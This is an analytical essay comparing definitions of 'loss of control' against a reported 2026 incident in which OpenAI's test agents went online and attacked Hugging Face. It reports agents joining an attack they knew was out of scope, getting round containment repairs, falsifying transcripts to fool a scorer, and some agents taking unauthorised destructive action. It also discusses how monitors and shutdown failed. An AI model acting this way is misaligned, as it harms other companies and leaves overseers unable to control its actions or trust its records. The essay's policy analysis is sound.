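Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, arguing that talk of "rogue" agents hides a series of decisions by OpenAI and that there is no evidence that people could not have controlled these agents. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) similarly complain that the UN panel treats corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. The complaint is only partly fair, since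 in its press release the panel names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

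Some of this disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. TIME's headline is about whether OpenAI *did* control its agents, while Nguyen and colleagues are writing about whether it *could* have. A system can be controllable without being under control, as a car is when its driver falls asleep.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI could have done better. It reports that the monitoring system it had by August, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its models were also over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when OpenAI tested them with the instructions and software of its public products. But OpenAI ran both checks after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June staff let the run continue after receiving an alert.

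Better containment might have prevented the attack without giving OpenAI much control over what the agents tried to do. OpenAI's July repairs closed the routes that staff knew about, but the agents still had the same aim and found others. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, but people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

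### Five verdicts

The table applies each definition to OpenAI's position between 8 July, when the agents got back online, and 29 July, when OpenAI stopped the last of the models. Verdicts marked "Inferred" follow from the definition and the published facts, but none of the commentators above states them in those terms.

| Definition | Was OpenAI in control? | Deciding fact | Origin of the verdict |
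|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward a goal | No | OpenAI wanted the agents offline and tried to block them, but they were back online within a day of testing resuming | Inferred |
| Responsiveness to human reasons | No | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway | Inferred |
| Correction and shutdown | Unclear | OpenAI could end the runs, but it had let one continue after an alert and did not see the July attack | Inferred |
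| Irreversibility | Control was not lost for good | OpenAI shut the models down within ten days of the alert on 19 July | Inferred |
| Unforeseen consequences | Does not say; some at OpenAI did not foresee the harm, but it may have been foreseeable | One team had seen agents online in late May | OpenAI for "unforeseen"; California alleges "foreseeable" |

The verdict under the steering definition is the least doubtful, although it applies only at one level. OpenAI lost control of its test and of the test's effects on another company, but it kept control over whether its models ran at all.

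Under the second definition, the tracking condition fails for most of the agents, because the reasons they responded to were not those of anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone on the board and because they were inclined to help their peers.

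According to OpenAI, a few agents either declined to take part or took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Nobody had authorised the destructive action either, so under the steering account the agents that took it were as far out of control as those they tried to stop. But they were responding to a reason that Hugging Face, at least, would endorse.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. The team that saw the agents online in May knew part of what was happening, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know why the message board mattered. This resembles the case of the programmers and commanders who each understand half of a weapon. But the condition is met if someone accountable was in a position to understand, even if they did not, and OpenAI's leaders could probably have found out by asking the right team.

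The shutdown verdict is unclear partly because OpenAI ended the runs itself. That shows people could stop the agents, but not whether the agents would have obeyed a request to shut down. The obvious evidence on vigilance is the decision of 27 June. Nguyen and colleagues make that decision look worse than it was, because their timeline mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under that date. METR counted those on a board that agents set up on 8 July. The staff on call in June saw something smaller, though they knew that agents were using a company service as an improvised message board.

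During the attack itself, Carey and Everitt's formula gives a strange result. It requires people to ask for a shutdown when what they can observe shows that continuing would be worse. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests, so its staff could observe very little, and the formula may count people as vigilant when they can see nothing wrong. The agents had also begun to falsify parts of their records. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it small in scale. Where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but the false records could also have misled anyone who relied on them.

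The fourth verdict depends on which official definition is used. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore regain control by switching off its own machines, so the incident does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would probably meet the European Code of Practice's definition, which depends only on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The UN panel's definition is close to the Code's. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the disclosed damage looks like a Deviation, the lowest grade, though nobody has published the full cost.

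On the fifth definition, AI safety researchers had foreseen harm of this general kind, having warned for years about agents that pursue the wrong goal and escape their limits. One of METR's investigators still titled a personal essay on the subject *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but people can expect a kind of event and be surprised by its scale or date.

Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. By late June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents could get online and work together, so the question is whether they also had reason to expect an attack on another company. OpenAI's own investigation found that in May, agents in unrelated training runs had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face. That would help California's argument if anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time, but the company's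 report does not establish that anyone did. Bonta's claim is for public nuisance rather than negligence, so the court may not have to decide whether this kind of harm was foreseeable.

### Comparing the framings

A regulator choosing among these five definitions would want one that outsiders can check, that produces a verdict before any harm occurs, that identifies who is responsible, and that doesn't cause too many false alarms. None of them does well on all four criteria.

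Consequences are the easiest for outsiders to check. Hugging Face discovered the break-in, measured some of the damage and published a warning before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classed the event as an "AI Incident" by 25 July because harm had occurred, which required no theory of control. The entry is from an automated monitor that does not represent the OECD's official views.

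Most of the other verdicts depend on OpenAI's records. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything the public knows comes from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not query the main model, and they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the transcripts. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. But the steering and shutdown verdicts both depend on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which was outside METR's remit. To judge whether the agents tracked human reasons, an outsider would need the agents' private reasoning, which few companies publish. Judging what was foreseeable would require knowing who had been told what. A court can at least order a company to hand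 over such records.

The steering account gives the earliest warning. OpenAI had set a clear goal that certain agents should have no internet access, but by 26 May some of them had it. Anyone applying the definition could have said then, more than six weeks before the break-in, that the company was failing to achieve its goal. A test of whether people could end the runs would have raised no concern, because they could. A definition based on irreversibility would also have given no verdict, though the warning signs that accompany it are more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the incident to the think tank's own list of warning signs, including the acquisition of resources without authorisation. Asking about unforeseen consequences could not have produced a verdict in May either, but it could have led to the useful question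 of what else agents might do once they were online.

The second and fifth framings are the most helpful on responsibility. Bonta said at a press conference that people cannot "pass off the blame to machines", and few of the commentators would disagree. Kapoor and Narayanan also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But criminal law may not cover a case like this. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if someone does it *knowingly*. If no person knew, there is a responsibility gap of the kind the tracing condition is meant to prevent. A test of reasonable foresight closes part of the gap, because it also covers people who should have known.

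Asking who could have stopped the agents gives a less fair answer, because it points first to the staff on call on 27 June, who may have had little information and perhaps little authority. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so the old rules may have been vague. If so, blaming the staff on call would excuse the people who wrote those rules.

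The steering account's weakness is false alarms. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of their test environments before and that the company always tries to patch the gaps. If every such event counts as a loss of control, people will soon stop worrying when they hear the phrase. Definitions based on irreversibility or great damage avoid this problem but miss too many incidents. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one.

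How much false alarms matter depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000 in lost research and a break-in costs $20 million. Pausing at every alert is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 400 is real. OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts, expecting staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A sensitive definition therefore works well for deciding when to pause a test but poorly for deciding when to call the attorney general.

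### Harm before deployment

OpenAI had not used its research model outside development and testing, and did not intend to. So a question about the unforeseen consequences of *deploying* a system, taken literally, would not have applied to this incident.

Even if we say the agents deployed themselves when they reached the internet, it was too late by then to require precautions. The wider question about *running* a system, already needed for the Uber test car, avoids this problem. Precautions can then depend on what the system could reach if its containment failed.

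This matters because companies have reasons to protect tests less than products. OpenAI turned safeguards off to see what its models could do, and it was not using its best monitors. A rule that applied only after deployment would not have covered the runs with the weakest protection. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in their earlier work they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. The cybersecurity researcher Scientific American interviewed said that models are now powerful enough for failures in evaluation to affect real systems.

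Widening the question would slow down safety research and other work if developers had to fully review every test, since they run a great many and most are harmless. A threshold based on a model's ability could help. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in training or evaluation.

### Cases that would separate the definitions

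One incident can't establish which definition is best. This one became famous because agents disobeyed, caused harm, got caught and belonged to a company that published a lot about them. Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel took up this incident before any other. It is also an easy case, because almost everyone agrees that something went badly wrong. There is a fault under most of the framings, and the main difference is where it lies.

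Cases in which an agent obeys with bad results, or disobeys with good ones, would be more informative. The hospital's purchasing agent is an example if it passes every test of obedience while the hospital becomes too dependent on it to switch it off. An agent might also break a rule to prevent harm, as a few of OpenAI's agents may have done when they interfered with the transfer of private data. Someone who cares about steering would object to that agent, while someone who cares about human reasons might approve.

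Even a large collection of disasters would not show how often a definition raises false alarms. Bonta mentions 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and researchers could learn a lot by applying each definition to all of them. But because all 80 are incidents, a definition that classed every system as out of control would score perfectly. A fair comparison would also need runs in which nothing happened. Assessors could receive the records of, say, 200 runs, each cut off at a random date, and judge them by one definition without knowing how they ended. If assessors using the steering account flagged 90 of the runs and only five of those later caused harm, a regulator would know roughly how often a warning preceded harm.
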